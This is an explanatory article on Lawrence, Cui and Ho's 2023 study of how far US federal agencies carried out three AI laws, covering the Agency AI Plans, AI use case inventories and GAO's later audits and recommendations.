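# "The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance": the 2023 study of US federal agencies by Lawrence, Cui and Ho

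## The question, the three laws and the method

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, asked whether the United States government can carry out goals for artificial intelligence (AI) that it has already put into law. They broke three binding federal measures from 2019 and 2020 into 45 separate instructions, and looked in the autumn of 2022 for public evidence that the responsible agencies had followed each one. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the instructions. They wanted to gauge state capacity, or bureaucratic capacity, which is a government's ability to do what its laws and policies say. This ability depends on staff, expertise, money and leadership.

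Lawrence, Cui and Ho study how agencies carry out laws that have already passed. Most argument about governing AI concerns earlier questions, such as whether the state should regulate directly, fund research, be a careful user of the technology or stand by while industry regulates itself. People also disagree about whether rules should be precise or broad, and whom they should bind. But even if a country settles these questions and passes a suitable law, the law will achieve little if the agency that owes a report has nobody who can write it. Studying laws already in force let the researchers hold the goals fixed, so that a shortfall would point to the execution or the drafting rather than to indecision about what the country wanted.

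The study first appeared on December 20, 2022, as a white paper titled *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) released it with the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). The revised version came out at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in Montréal in August 2023. It runs to 47 pages, most of them appendices. Its evidence still dates from late 2022, except for an added appendix that follows the AI inventories of a small group of agencies up to July 3, 2023.

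Christie Lawrence was at Stanford Law School and the Harvard Kennedy School at the time, and Isaac Cui was at Stanford Law School. Daniel E. Ho is a Stanford professor of law and political science who directs RegLab and is an associate director of HAI, according to Stanford HAI's *Daniel E. Ho*. Cui is listed second on both versions. The paper doesn't list who did which work, so readers can't tell from it which searches or arguments were Cui's. Ho returned to the subject without Cui or Lawrence in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), which examined later executive actions on AI.

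### What the three laws required

Two of the three laws are executive orders. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) describes these as directives that require executive branch officials to take or stop some action on policy or management. Each has a number and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An order binds the agencies under the president, but a later president can revoke it, and outsiders generally cannot go to court to enforce it. For example, the AI order that the White House (2025) issued that January has a closing clause under which it creates no right enforceable against the United States or its officials. When an agency ignores such an order, the pressure to comply therefore has to come from the White House, Congress or embarrassment, and the agency can be embarrassed only if outsiders can find out.

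President Donald Trump signed the AI Leadership Order (Executive Order 13859) on February 11, 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative and gave agencies six objectives: to invest in AI research, open up federal data, models and computing power, reduce barriers to the use of AI, shape technical standards, train a workforce, and protect the country's advantage in the technology. Under these sat more definite tasks:

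- Agencies that do AI research had to treat it as a priority when they drew up their budgets.
- The departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, along with NASA and the National Science Foundation, had to favor AI work when allocating high-performance computing.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to plan the government's part in setting technical standards.
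- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, had 180 days to tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI outside government. Agencies with regulatory powers then had a further 180 days to write an Agency AI Plan, stating their authority over AI and what they meant to do with it.

The Trustworthy AI Order (Executive Order 13960) concerns the government's own use of AI. Trump signed it on December 3, 2020, according to the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020). The study dates both orders by their publication in the Federal Register, a few days after each was signed. Under the order's nine principles, AI used by the government should be lawful; performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable.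 OMB had to publish a roadmap of the guidance it would write to put the principles into practice. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which administers federal hiring rules, had to work out how staff rotation programs could bring in more people with AI expertise.

The order's best-known requirement is the AI use case inventory, a yearly public list of the ways an agency uses AI. The military, the intelligence community and independent regulatory agencies (such as the Securities and Exchange Commission) were exempt. Other agencies could leave out classified and sensitive uses, AI in national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, and research and development. The Chief Information Officers Council, a body of federal technology chiefs, had to issue instructions first. Agencies then had 180 days to compile the list, 60 more days to share it with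 one another, and 120 days from completion to publish it. The council issued its instructions in the fall of 2021 and set March 22, 2022 as the date for the first lists. Congress has since written the requirement into statute in the defense authorization act for 2023.

The AI in Government Act is the only statute of the three. Congress passed it as part of the large spending law for 2021. The act required the General Services Administration, which handles federal buying and buildings, to set up a center of excellence to help agencies adopt AI. OMB had until October 2021 to issue a memorandum on acquiring AI, reducing discriminatory bias and promoting innovation, and every agency had until April 2022 to post a plan for following it. OPM had to give Congress a plan for an AI occupational series (an official federal job category) by May 2021. By July 2022, it had to create the series and estimate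 how many AI workers each agency needed. Congress later told OMB to consider the Trustworthy AI Order's principles when writing the memorandum, in a provision that CustomsMobile reproduces among its notes to the U.S. Code.

### From legal text to a verdict

Lawrence, Cui and Ho first extracted every line-level requirement from the three texts. A line-level requirement is a single instruction that a named federal body "shall" do something, such as "shall publish," "shall budget" or "shall consider." For each one, they recorded the passage, the responsible body, the expected result, any deadline, the type of requirement and its status.

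They sorted requirements into three types. A time-boxed requirement has a deadline, such as a report due within 90 days. An open-ended requirement calls for a document or a result but sets no date. An ongoing requirement has no deadline and usually no product, as when agencies "shall pursue" an objective or provide expertise to a committee. They also counted yearly routines without a fixed date as ongoing.

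| Law | Time-boxed | Open-ended | Ongoing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Leadership Order | 11 | 2 | 10 | 23 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 12 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| AI in Government Act | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

That makes 46 requirements. Lawrence, Cui and Ho dropped one in the Trustworthy AI Order because its deadline had not yet passed, which leaves 45. The count involves some judgment. One clause of the AI Leadership Order yields two requirements, while five consecutive subsections elsewhere in it count as one, so another reader could reach a different denominator without making a mistake.

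Lawrence, Cui and Ho then rated each requirement "implemented," "not implemented" or "not known," based on the public evidence as of November 23, 2022. They rated a requirement with a deadline as implemented if the result existed, even if it came late, and as not implemented if no public information confirmed that the agency had met it. A requirement with no defined product counted as implemented if public information strongly suggested that agencies were acting on it. Requirements without a deadline counted as not implemented if public information strongly suggested that nothing had happened. Everything else was "not known," typically because nobody had to report on it. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they assumed good faith and decided in the agency's favor.

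Under these rules, a task with a deadline and no public trace could be coded as either "not implemented" or "not known." The choice seems to have depended on whether the law called for disclosure, though the appendix does not make this explicit. The authors coded 12 of the 26 time-boxed requirements in the final count as "not known." The appendix's example of a requirement coded "not implemented" on strong public evidence is the national security memorandum associated with the AI Leadership Order, but the paper's tally for that order lists only the Agency AI Plans in that category. The paper also reports no measure of how far separate coders agreed, which would have helped because "strongly supported" is open to interpretation.

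For the Agency AI Plans and the AI use case inventories the authors did something more concrete. They went looking for each document, agency by agency, in four ways that any member of the public could repeat:

1. They visited the web address set aside for the document. OMB had ordered agencies to post their plans on, or link them from, a "guidance" page on their own sites, and the Chief Information Officers Council had encouraged a standard address for inventories.
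2. They ran a Google search on the agency's name plus fixed key words, and tried its acronym or common name if the full name turned up nothing.
3. They put the same key words into the search box on the agency's own site, or its parent agency's site if it had none.
4. They looked in the collections on AI.gov, the website of the government's National AI Initiative.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho counted a document as found if any one search route turned it up. They kept the searches simple because the documents existed to inform the public, and a citizen should not need a research team to find one.

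### Which agencies had to comply

To identify missing documents, the study needed to know which agencies had to produce them. The AI Leadership Order required "implementing agencies" that also had regulatory authorities to write a plan. It defined implementing agencies as those that do basic AI research, develop and deploy AI, give educational grants, and regulate AI applications, "as determined by" the co-chairs of the White House's Select Committee on AI. Read literally, this definition would probably cover very few agencies, because an agency would have to do all four. Neither the committee nor OMB's memorandum provided a list. The authors asked a member of the committee which agencies were covered and got no answer.

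The government never confirmed which agencies had to publish a plan, so Lawrence, Cui and Ho approximated the list. They started with the 15 executive departments and six other Cabinet-level bodies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and left out Cabinet members whose offices make no rules, such as the ambassador to the United Nations. They then added the 19 independent regulatory agencies named in federal law and the US Agency for International Development, for a total of 41. They accept that the list may be too long or too short. Its unlikely members include OMB, which wrote the memorandum that the plans were meant to follow, and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small tribunal for workplace safety disputes. Any percentage of agencies that "failed" to publish a plan therefore depends on this unconfirmed list.

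The difficulty with the inventories was the number of agencies. Lawrence, Cui and Ho started from 278 agencies and sub-agencies in a sourcebook compiled for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. To reach their final list of 220, they removed the Department of Defense and everything within it, the intelligence community, the 19 independent regulatory agencies, and bodies that no longer existed or had changed their names. They also added the Executive Office of the President, though they doubted that it is an "agency".

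Many of the 220 agencies are tiny, and some may have had no AI to list. Lawrence, Cui and Ho therefore repeated the count for two narrower groups: 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, and 49 that were already using or considering AI, according to a 2020 report by Ho and others to the Administrative Conference. They ran every count twice, once treating sub-agencies separately and once counting them as part of their parent agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, is part of the Department of Transportation in the second count. Combining agencies this way reduces the three groups to 78, 37 and 23.

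### What public evidence can show

This method cannot distinguish an agency that did the work but told nobody from one that did nothing. Lawrence, Cui and Ho warn that they may therefore have underestimated implementation. But they argue that disclosure was part of what the laws required. If an inventory exists but cannot be found with four sensible searches, the agency has still not given the public what the order promised. They also count their own trouble tracking the requirements as evidence of poor reporting.

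This reply seems right for the plans and the inventories, but it is weaker for duties that officials could carry out entirely in private. The AI Leadership Order required agencies to report to the Select Committee each year on their fellowship programs, but nothing required anyone to publish those reports. The authors sensibly marked that duty "not known." They were stricter with the plan that OPM had to send Congress under the AI in Government Act, which they coded as not implemented, although a plan can reach a congressional committee without being posted online. The share of requirements that the authors could not verify as implemented is therefore an upper bound on the share that agencies neglected.

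The coding also makes failure easier to record for some duties than for others. All seven requirements that the study marked "not implemented" had deadlines. Many of the 19 without a deadline probably could not have been marked that way, since almost any activity is compatible with having "considered" something. A law full of vague duties will therefore produce fewer recorded failures and more unknowns than a law with firm dates. Differences in failure rates among the three laws would partly reflect how they were drafted.

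The implemented share does not, however, measure punctuality. A report on cloud computing for AI research counts as implemented even though it arrived about 16 months after its deadline.

Some failures depend on others. The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue a memorandum and agencies to post plans for following it. Agencies could not post those plans because OMB had not issued the memorandum, but the tally counts two separate failures among the law's six requirements. The tally also gives a minor report the same weight as a government-wide mandate. The authors concede that not all provisions matter equally, and they published the full line-by-line tracker so that readers can recalculate the total with different weights.

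## The 45 requirements and the plans for regulating AI

As of November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could confirm that agencies had carried out 12 of the 45 requirements (27 percent). They judged that agencies had failed to carry out 7 (16 percent), and they could not tell for the other 26 (58 percent). These totals come from adding up the tables in the appendix, which list every requirement by section number.

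| Law | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Leadership Order | 9 (39%) | 1 (4%) | 13 (57%) | 23 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) | 1 (17%) | 6 |
| All three | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) | 45 |

The paper's appendix tables are the best source for its figures, because there are errors elsewhere in the paper. The summary table in the body reverses the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings, which makes the AI in Government Act look like the best implemented of the three laws when it had the highest rate of failure. The text beside that table gives the number of implemented requirements as 11, or roughly 27 percent, but 11 of 45 is 24 percent, and 27 percent would require 12. A passage in the appendix puts the unknown share for the Trustworthy AI Order at 54 percent,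 although the table for that order lists 12 of 16, or 75 percent. The abstract's "fewer than 40 percent" is correct but imprecise, and may come from the 39 percent for the AI Leadership Order, the best result of the three. These errors don't affect the paper's argument.

The AI Leadership Order produced some substantial work. NIST published its plan for technical standards in August 2019, OMB issued its memorandum on regulating AI, and agencies began reporting their spending on AI research in a yearly supplement to the president's budget.

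The other two laws have only three successes, two of which predate the laws, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of the same three laws by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch for Congress. The General Services Administration (GSA) set up its AI center of excellence in the fall of 2019, more than a year before the AI in Government Act required one. In March 2020 it also opened an AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which brings technologists into government for a year or two, and the Trustworthy AI Order called for that track nine months later. The third success was the Chief Information Officers Council's instructions for the AI use case inventories.

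### Deadlines

Lawrence and colleagues report that deadlines helped in the two executive orders. Agencies had verifiably carried out 7 of the 22 requirements with a deadline (32 percent) and 4 of the 17 without one (24 percent). The gap is small, and two more successes among the requirements without a deadline would have reversed it. It also disappears when the statute's requirements are included.

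| Law | Implemented, with a deadline | Implemented, without a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Leadership Order | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 2 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| AI in Government Act | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| All three | 7 of 26 (27%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The rates even out because the study recorded all four duties with deadlines in the AI in Government Act as failures: OPM's plan for an AI job series, the series itself with its workforce estimates, OMB's memorandum on buying and using AI, and the agencies' plans for following that memorandum.

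The study gives little evidence that legal deadlines make agencies more likely to carry out requirements. Deadlines do seem to make it easier to tell whether a requirement was met. The authors could not determine the status of 12 of the 26 requirements with deadlines, compared with 14 of the 19 without. Part of that difference comes from their coding rules, which made it hard to record a failure when a requirement had no deadline.

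The cloud computing report was one of several requirements that agencies met late. OMB's memorandum on regulation was due around August 2019, but OMB published it on November 17, 2020. That delay is closer to 15 months than the roughly 16 that Lawrence, Cui and Ho count. OMB's request for public comments on access to federal data was about two months late.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho answer the objection about equal weights by saying that major items are among those missing. This seems right for the seven recorded failures, which are the four duties in the statute, the Agency AI Plans, the publication of the inventories, and OMB's public roadmap of the guidance it would write on government AI. None of these seems minor, except perhaps the roadmap. Whether to count the roadmap as a failure was also a close call, since a 2021 federal data strategy did set out four AI milestones. Lawrence, Cui and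 Ho decided that the strategy fell short because it did not mention the policy documents the order referred to.

The reply is weaker for the 26 requirements whose status is unknown. Some are important, such as opening up federal data and source code for AI research, while others only require agencies to take part in interagency committees. A weighted score would depend heavily on what agencies had done about the important ones, which the study could not determine.

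### The Agency AI Plans

The Agency AI Plans were the only recorded failure under the AI Leadership Order. The plans had to follow OMB's memorandum on regulation, M-21-06. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the memorandum set out ten principles, including public participation, scientific integrity, fairness, safety and weighing costs against benefits. OMB told agencies to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth," and suggested alternatives to regulation such as voluntary standards and pilot programs with waivers from existing rules. The memorandum did not cover the government's own use of AI.

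OMB supplied a template for the plans. Each agency had to list:

- the laws that gave it authority to regulate AI
- the AI-related information it collected from the businesses it regulated, and any legal limits on collecting or sharing it
- the AI applications within its authority that deserved priority
- the regulatory barriers to AI that outsiders had pointed out
- any regulatory action it was planning or considering

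Agencies had to send the plans to OMB by May 17, 2021. Eighteen months later, the authors found plans from 5 of the 41 agencies on their list (12 percent): the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

HHS responded thoroughly. It named 11 statutes, two of which do not mention AI but might give HHS some authority over health data or health technology. It also listed 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and 4 planned actions. Seven of the priority uses were private-sector applications that HHS regulates, such as an algorithm for treating wrist fractures. The barriers included data silos and worries about HIPAA, the health privacy law. The planned actions included clinical holds, which stop the testing of a medical device on patients.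 Lawrence, Cui and Ho attribute this thoroughness to earlier work on AI. HHS already had an AI strategy and a guide to trustworthy AI, and the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had an action plan for medical devices that use AI.

The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every field. Lawrence, Cui and Ho take this as a sign that some agencies made no real attempt to identify their powers. That may be a little unfair to Energy, which later told GAO that it had no regulatory authority over AI. The memorandum also asked for laws "specifically governing agency regulation of AI applications." An official who took "specifically" literally could answer "None" in good faith, while HHS read the same question broadly and included laws that never mention AI.

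The other three plans also named no law that would let their agencies regulate AI. Veterans Affairs listed 14 priority uses, such as identifying patients at risk of suicide, and three privacy laws that it considered barriers. EPA mentioned a few uses that would serve its own goals. USAID had nothing to report under any heading. HHS was therefore the only one of the 41 agencies to publish a plan that identified any power to regulate AI.

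Among the 36 agencies without a plan, "The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance" singles out the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. Transportation is the most surprising, because it contains both the Federal Aviation Administration and the agency that sets safety standards for cars. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission had no plan either, and neither did OMB. Homeland Security, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published broader strategies for AI or data, but Lawrence, Cui and Ho did not count these strategies because they contained too little about regulation.

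### Who was supposed to write one

Lawrence, Cui and Ho had to approximate the list of covered agencies, but the government turned out to have one. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies in the audit as "implementing agencies." OSTP had not told the agencies. Its officials said that those with a member on the White House's Select Committee on AI should have known, but some did not. Two agencies told GAO that they did not know whether they were covered, and another said only that it was "likely."

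OSTP's list matches the study's poorly. It includes NASA and the National Science Foundation, which the study left out, and omits Housing and Urban Development, one of the agencies without a published plan that the study singles out. It also omits EPA and USAID, so two of the five published plans came from agencies that OSTP had not designated.

An agency on the list had to write a plan only if it was an implementing agency with regulatory authority. Six agencies told GAO that they had such authority over AI. By September 2023, HHS and the Justice Department had written plans, and the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation had not. On this narrow reading of the duty, four of six agencies had failed, compared with 36 of 41 in the study. Lawrence and colleagues had found no plan from Justice in 2022. The department may have written one later, or may not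 have posted it where a citizen would find it.

The narrow reading is flawed too, because GAO relied on agencies to say whether they had authority over AI. Sixteen said they had none, including Commerce, Labor, the Treasury and EPA. The audit also left out nearly all the independent regulatory agencies, although OMB had addressed M-21-06 to them as well. The true failure rate probably lies between the two figures, but nobody can calculate it without agreeing on which agencies had to comply.

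The four departments without plans gave GAO different reasons. Interior said it lacked resources. Homeland Security had set up a working group but had no timetable, and other agencies were reviewing Transportation's draft. Agriculture said its AI work was mostly internal research, which doesn't justify the missing plan, since the plans were supposed to cover AI outside the department.

### What GAO's audit adds to the count

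GAO had better access than the Stanford researchers. Between April 2022 and December 2023, its auditors asked agencies for internal documents and interviewed officials. They covered fewer agencies, only the 23 civilian ones among the 24 CFO Act agencies (the large agencies that OMB supervises most closely). They tested 18 requirements from the three laws and M-21-06.

The audit shows that the study should have counted at least one more requirement as implemented. OPM sent Congress its plan for the AI job series in December 2021, about seven months late, and the study counted late work as implemented.

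Agencies had not fully met three of the requirements whose status the study listed as unknown. GAO found that, as of September 2023, OPM had neither listed the government's staff rotation programs nor reported on how those programs could bring in more AI expertise, both of which the Trustworthy AI Order required. The order also told agencies to make a plan to fix or retire each AI system that broke its rules. Of the 20 agencies that reported using or planning to use AI, eight had no such plan and two had only part of one.

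With these corrections, the tally for November 2022 becomes 13 implemented, 9 not implemented and 23 unknown. The implemented share rises slightly, to 29 percent, and the recorded failures rise from 7 to 9. The added failures suggest that Lawrence, Cui and Ho were right to worry about the unknowns and were not simply missing work agencies had done in private. But the three corrected cases are too few to predict how the other 23 would turn out.

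### The fate of the recommendations

GAO ended its audit with 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen were about errors and gaps in the AI use case inventories. In ten others, GAO asked agencies to finish their plans for fixing or retiring AI systems, and in four it asked for the missing Agency AI Plans. The other six went to OMB, OPM and OSTP, whose work the rest of the government was waiting for.

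By August 2024, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, according to the online status list for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). OPM carried out two with a February 2024 memorandum that listed the rotation programs and recommended ways to expand them. Transportation carried out the third when it sent OMB its Agency AI Plan in April 2024, almost three years after the deadline. The fourth was for OMB's roadmap, and GAO accepted President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as a substitute because the order listed the guidance that OMB would write and the dates for it.

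The count was still four in July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior had promised to finish their Agency AI Plans by the end of 2024, but GAO had not credited any of them with doing so. President Trump had revoked the Biden order in January 2025, along with the document that had served as the roadmap.

The figure of four out of 35 understates progress, because GAO keeps a recommendation open until an agency completes every part of it and supplies the evidence. OMB's memorandum is the clearest example. OMB published a draft in November 2023 and the final version in March 2024, two and a half years late. As of May 2024, GAO was keeping the recommendation open only because OMB had not given agencies a template for their plans. OMB added separate guidance on buying AI in September 2024 and replaced both documents in April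 2025. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update the guidance again by April 2027.

OPM made less progress on the job series. In July 2023 it published a list of the skills that AI jobs require, and by May 2024 it had also estimated the number of AI positions and forecast future needs. But it had not created the series, and the recommendation was still open in July 2025. OPM officials had told GAO that other demands from Congress had delayed the decision. They also doubted that a single series made sense, because AI work spans many occupations. That view is reasonable, but the act let OPM accommodate it by updating an existing series instead.

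OSTP rejected the recommendation that it tell agencies whether they had to write an Agency AI Plan, and as of July 2024 GAO had heard nothing further from OSTP. The duty still stood in July 2025, when GAO listed both executive orders, the statute and M-21-06 among the sources of agencies' current obligations. The AI Leadership Order also still requires the Select Committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which OSTP says no longer exists.

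GAO later turned to agencies' purchases of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026. GAO reports that agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. The auditors examined 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. They found that the agencies they studied were not systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, though GAO considers doing so a necessary first step toward following the White House's guidance.

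## The public lists of AI uses

Far more agencies had to publish an AI use case inventory than had to write an Agency AI Plan. In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues found no inventory from nearly half of the agencies already known to be using or considering AI. Other ways of counting put that share between 23 and 78 percent.

### What agencies had to list

The Trustworthy AI Order covered new and existing uses of AI, systems that agencies built or bought, and AI embedded in larger systems. Agencies also had to identify any use that conflicted with the order's principles. But the order's exemptions were also broad, and included research and common commercial products.

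Defense, intelligence and national security uses remain exempt. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, point out that these are often the areas outsiders most want to know about. As another source of evidence, they ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on about 3,000 public documents from American and Chinese government sources. In *Military Review*, a US Army journal, the detector flagged an average of 10 percent of each document in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2021. This kind of test can find signs of AI writing, but not an exempt agency's other uses of AI.

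Lawrence, Cui and Ho give March 2022 as the deadline for posting the first inventories, but their appendix implies that it was about July 20. Agencies had until March 22 to upload a spreadsheet to an internal government site, and the order allowed another 120 days for publication. The authors began searching in late October, after both dates had passed.

The Advancing American AI Act put the duty to publish a yearly inventory into statute in December 2022, giving it a firmer basis than an order that a president can revoke. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) cited both the act and President Biden's AI order. Biden's order has since ended, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still requires the inventory. The requirement might have continued even without the act, since President Trump's 2020 order remained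 in force.

Few other countries impose such a duty. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite a survey of 36 countries by the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development. Governments in 35 of them used AI, but only three countries reported a mandatory register of uses. Another ten had registers that agencies could choose to contribute to.

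### How the denominator sets the result

The study's results for November 2022 show how much a failure rate can depend on who is in the count:

| Agencies counted | Total | No inventory found | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, with sub-agencies separate | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| All, parent agencies only | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| Over 400 employees, with sub-agencies separate | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Over 400 employees, parent agencies only | 37 | 21 | 57% |
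| Known AI uses, with sub-agencies separate | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Known AI uses, parent agencies only | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| CFO Act agencies that the order covered | 22 | 5 | 23% |

Every row comes from the same search. The last row is from the paper's appendix, which reports that 17 of the 22 CFO Act agencies (77 percent) had published an inventory or a statement that they had no relevant uses. The study also found that 17 of the 78 parent agencies had published one or the other. These must be the same 17, because every CFO Act agency is a parent agency, so the search found nothing from the other 56 parent agencies. The order applied to small agencies too, but apparently only the large CFO Act agencies had acted on it.

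Many of those 56 may have had nothing to report. Neither the order nor the Chief Information Officers Council's instructions made clear whether an agency without AI had to post an empty list. Lawrence, Cui and Ho therefore took independent evidence of which agencies used AI from *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report to the Administrative Conference. Between January and August 2019, the report's researchers had searched public sources on 142 large agencies and found 157 uses at 64 of them. They counted a use only if the agency had deployed machine learning for a core function or considered doing so. Lawrence, Cui and Ho removed the agencies that the order exempted, which left 49 agencies.

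This census was three years old and included planned uses, so some of the systems might never have gone into service. The authors rechecked the 23 parent agencies and remained unsure about two that had not published inventories, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission. Without them, the share of agencies missing an inventory falls from 11 of 23 to 9 of 21, or 43 percent. But the census covered only machine learning, while the order defined AI more broadly, and agencies had probably adopted more AI since 2019.

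The Justice Department's result depends on whether its sub-agencies are counted separately. Justice published an inventory, and 14 of its sub-agencies were on the study's list of 220. The inventory included uses from only two of them, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The study therefore counted three successes (the department and these two) and 12 failures, for a failure rate of 80 percent. In the count of parent agencies, Justice is a single success.

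The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 23 parent agencies with known AI uses had published an inventory. The count is 11 in the text, but 12 in the table that names the agencies. The table is probably right, since it agrees with the summary figures. In the table, the authors counted the Department of Housing and Urban Development among the 11 agencies that had not published an inventory, because it reported no relevant uses when they had strong evidence of some.

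The agencies with known AI uses are the fairest group for judging whether agencies broke the rule, because having nothing to list rarely explains why one of them published no list. The CFO Act figure is a better indication of how much federal AI the lists could have covered. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that AI use remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

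### What the published lists left out

Even the CFO Act figure overstates disclosure, because some of the published inventories had large gaps. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks travelers entering and leaving the country with a facial recognition system called the Traveler Verification Service. The inventory of its parent department, Homeland Security, included other CBP uses but omitted this one. Secrecy can't be the reason, because CBP had already built a public website about the system and published six privacy assessments of it.

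The Social Security Administration listed five uses but left out its Anti-Fraud Enterprise System, which uses predictive analytics to pick out high-risk transactions for review. The agency had published a privacy assessment of this system too. This is a slightly weaker example of an omission, because the agency did not seem to have fully implemented the system.

The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from only three of its offices: 34 from Idaho National Laboratory, 10 from the Office of Electricity and one from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Lawrence, Cui and Ho find it implausible that this list is complete. In 2020 the department's fossil energy office alone had advertised more than 60 AI projects. They suspect that only the three listed offices had appointed someone to handle the inventory. The research exemption might have covered some of the fossil energy projects, but it would be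 surprising if it covered every AI use in the rest of the department.

Neither the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) nor its parent department, the Treasury, had an inventory. The IRS uses machine learning to detect tax refund fraud in its Return Review Program, which several oversight bodies had already criticized in public reports. The public could learn about the program from those reports, but not from an inventory, which the order required for that purpose.

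The entries varied in detail. US Citizenship and Immigration Services estimated that a model that predicts which fingerprint submissions the FBI will reject could catch 98 percent of rejections, but would require retaking prints in 11 percent of encounters. The FBI wrote that it could test and audit its software for ranking tips from the public. It gave no measure of the software's performance, and the order did not seem to require one.

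### What the instructions left open

Three gaps in the rules made the inventories hard to interpret, and may also have discouraged some agencies from filing. One was that the rules left it unclear what it meant when an agency published nothing. HUD, NIST and the National Science Foundation each stated publicly that they had no uses to report, but readers could not tell whether an agency that published nothing had no AI or had ignored the order. For this reason, Lawrence, Cui and Ho argue that even an empty list would be worth posting.

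The rules also left open how a department and its sub-agencies should divide the work. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, could have published its own inventory or contributed to the Department of Transportation's. Every inventory except NIST's came from a parent agency, and some depended heavily on one contributor. The US Geological Survey supplied 55 of the Interior Department's 65 uses. Some of these were apparently joint projects with the Fish and Wildlife Service, which reported none of its own.

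The other difficulty was the definition of AI, which the order took from a 2019 defense law. It includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task." Agencies had to apply this wording while deciding what counted as research or as a common commercial product. The Commerce Department's results look arbitrary. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses related to scientific research, most of the department's 49, while NIST, a research agency in the same department, listed none.

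### After the white paper

In the revised study, published in August 2023, Lawrence, Cui and Ho reported that eight agencies had published an inventory or an explanation since the white paper: Education, HUD, Interior, Treasury, Transportation, the General Services Administration, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Office of Personnel Management. Only five of these were new, because the study's own table already lists inventories for Interior and Transportation in November 2022, and HUD had already posted its statement. The other five were the CFO Act agencies that had been missing, so by then all 22 had responded in some form.

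Lawrence, Cui and Ho are careful about taking credit. They applaud the agencies only "to the extent" that the research prompted them to act. The agencies had other plausible reasons to act, since Congress made the inventories a statutory duty the same month the white paper came out, and the order required a new inventory every year anyway.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho also warn against treating publication as the goal. If agencies post lists mainly to improve their score, the score stops being a good sign of whether they are planning for AI. The SBA may be an example. Their updated tracker still marks it as non-compliant, despite its response, because of strong evidence that it had AI uses. Publication also did not guarantee accuracy. Later in 2023, GAO found that 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed were incomplete or inaccurate.

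### Growth from 2023 to 2025

OMB now combines the agencies' inventories into one public file. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the files for 2023, 2024 and 2025. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over.) Entries rose from 710 to 2,133 and then to 3,611. The data fields for each entry rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36.

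The 2025 total was 69 percent higher than the corrected 2024 total, though news reports described the increase as a doubling. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, for instance, describes the 2025 total, with entries from 56 agencies, as "more than doubling" the previous year's. That is true only compared with the first 2024 release. OMB initially published about 1,700 uses for that year, and late submissions raised the figure to 2,133, according to FedScoop.

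The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much AI the government uses, because some of the most widespread AI has no entry of its own. In 2025 OMB moved common commercial AI into a separate file, where each agency reports once for the whole agency. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in that file named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The file has no questions about the data involved or who oversees it.

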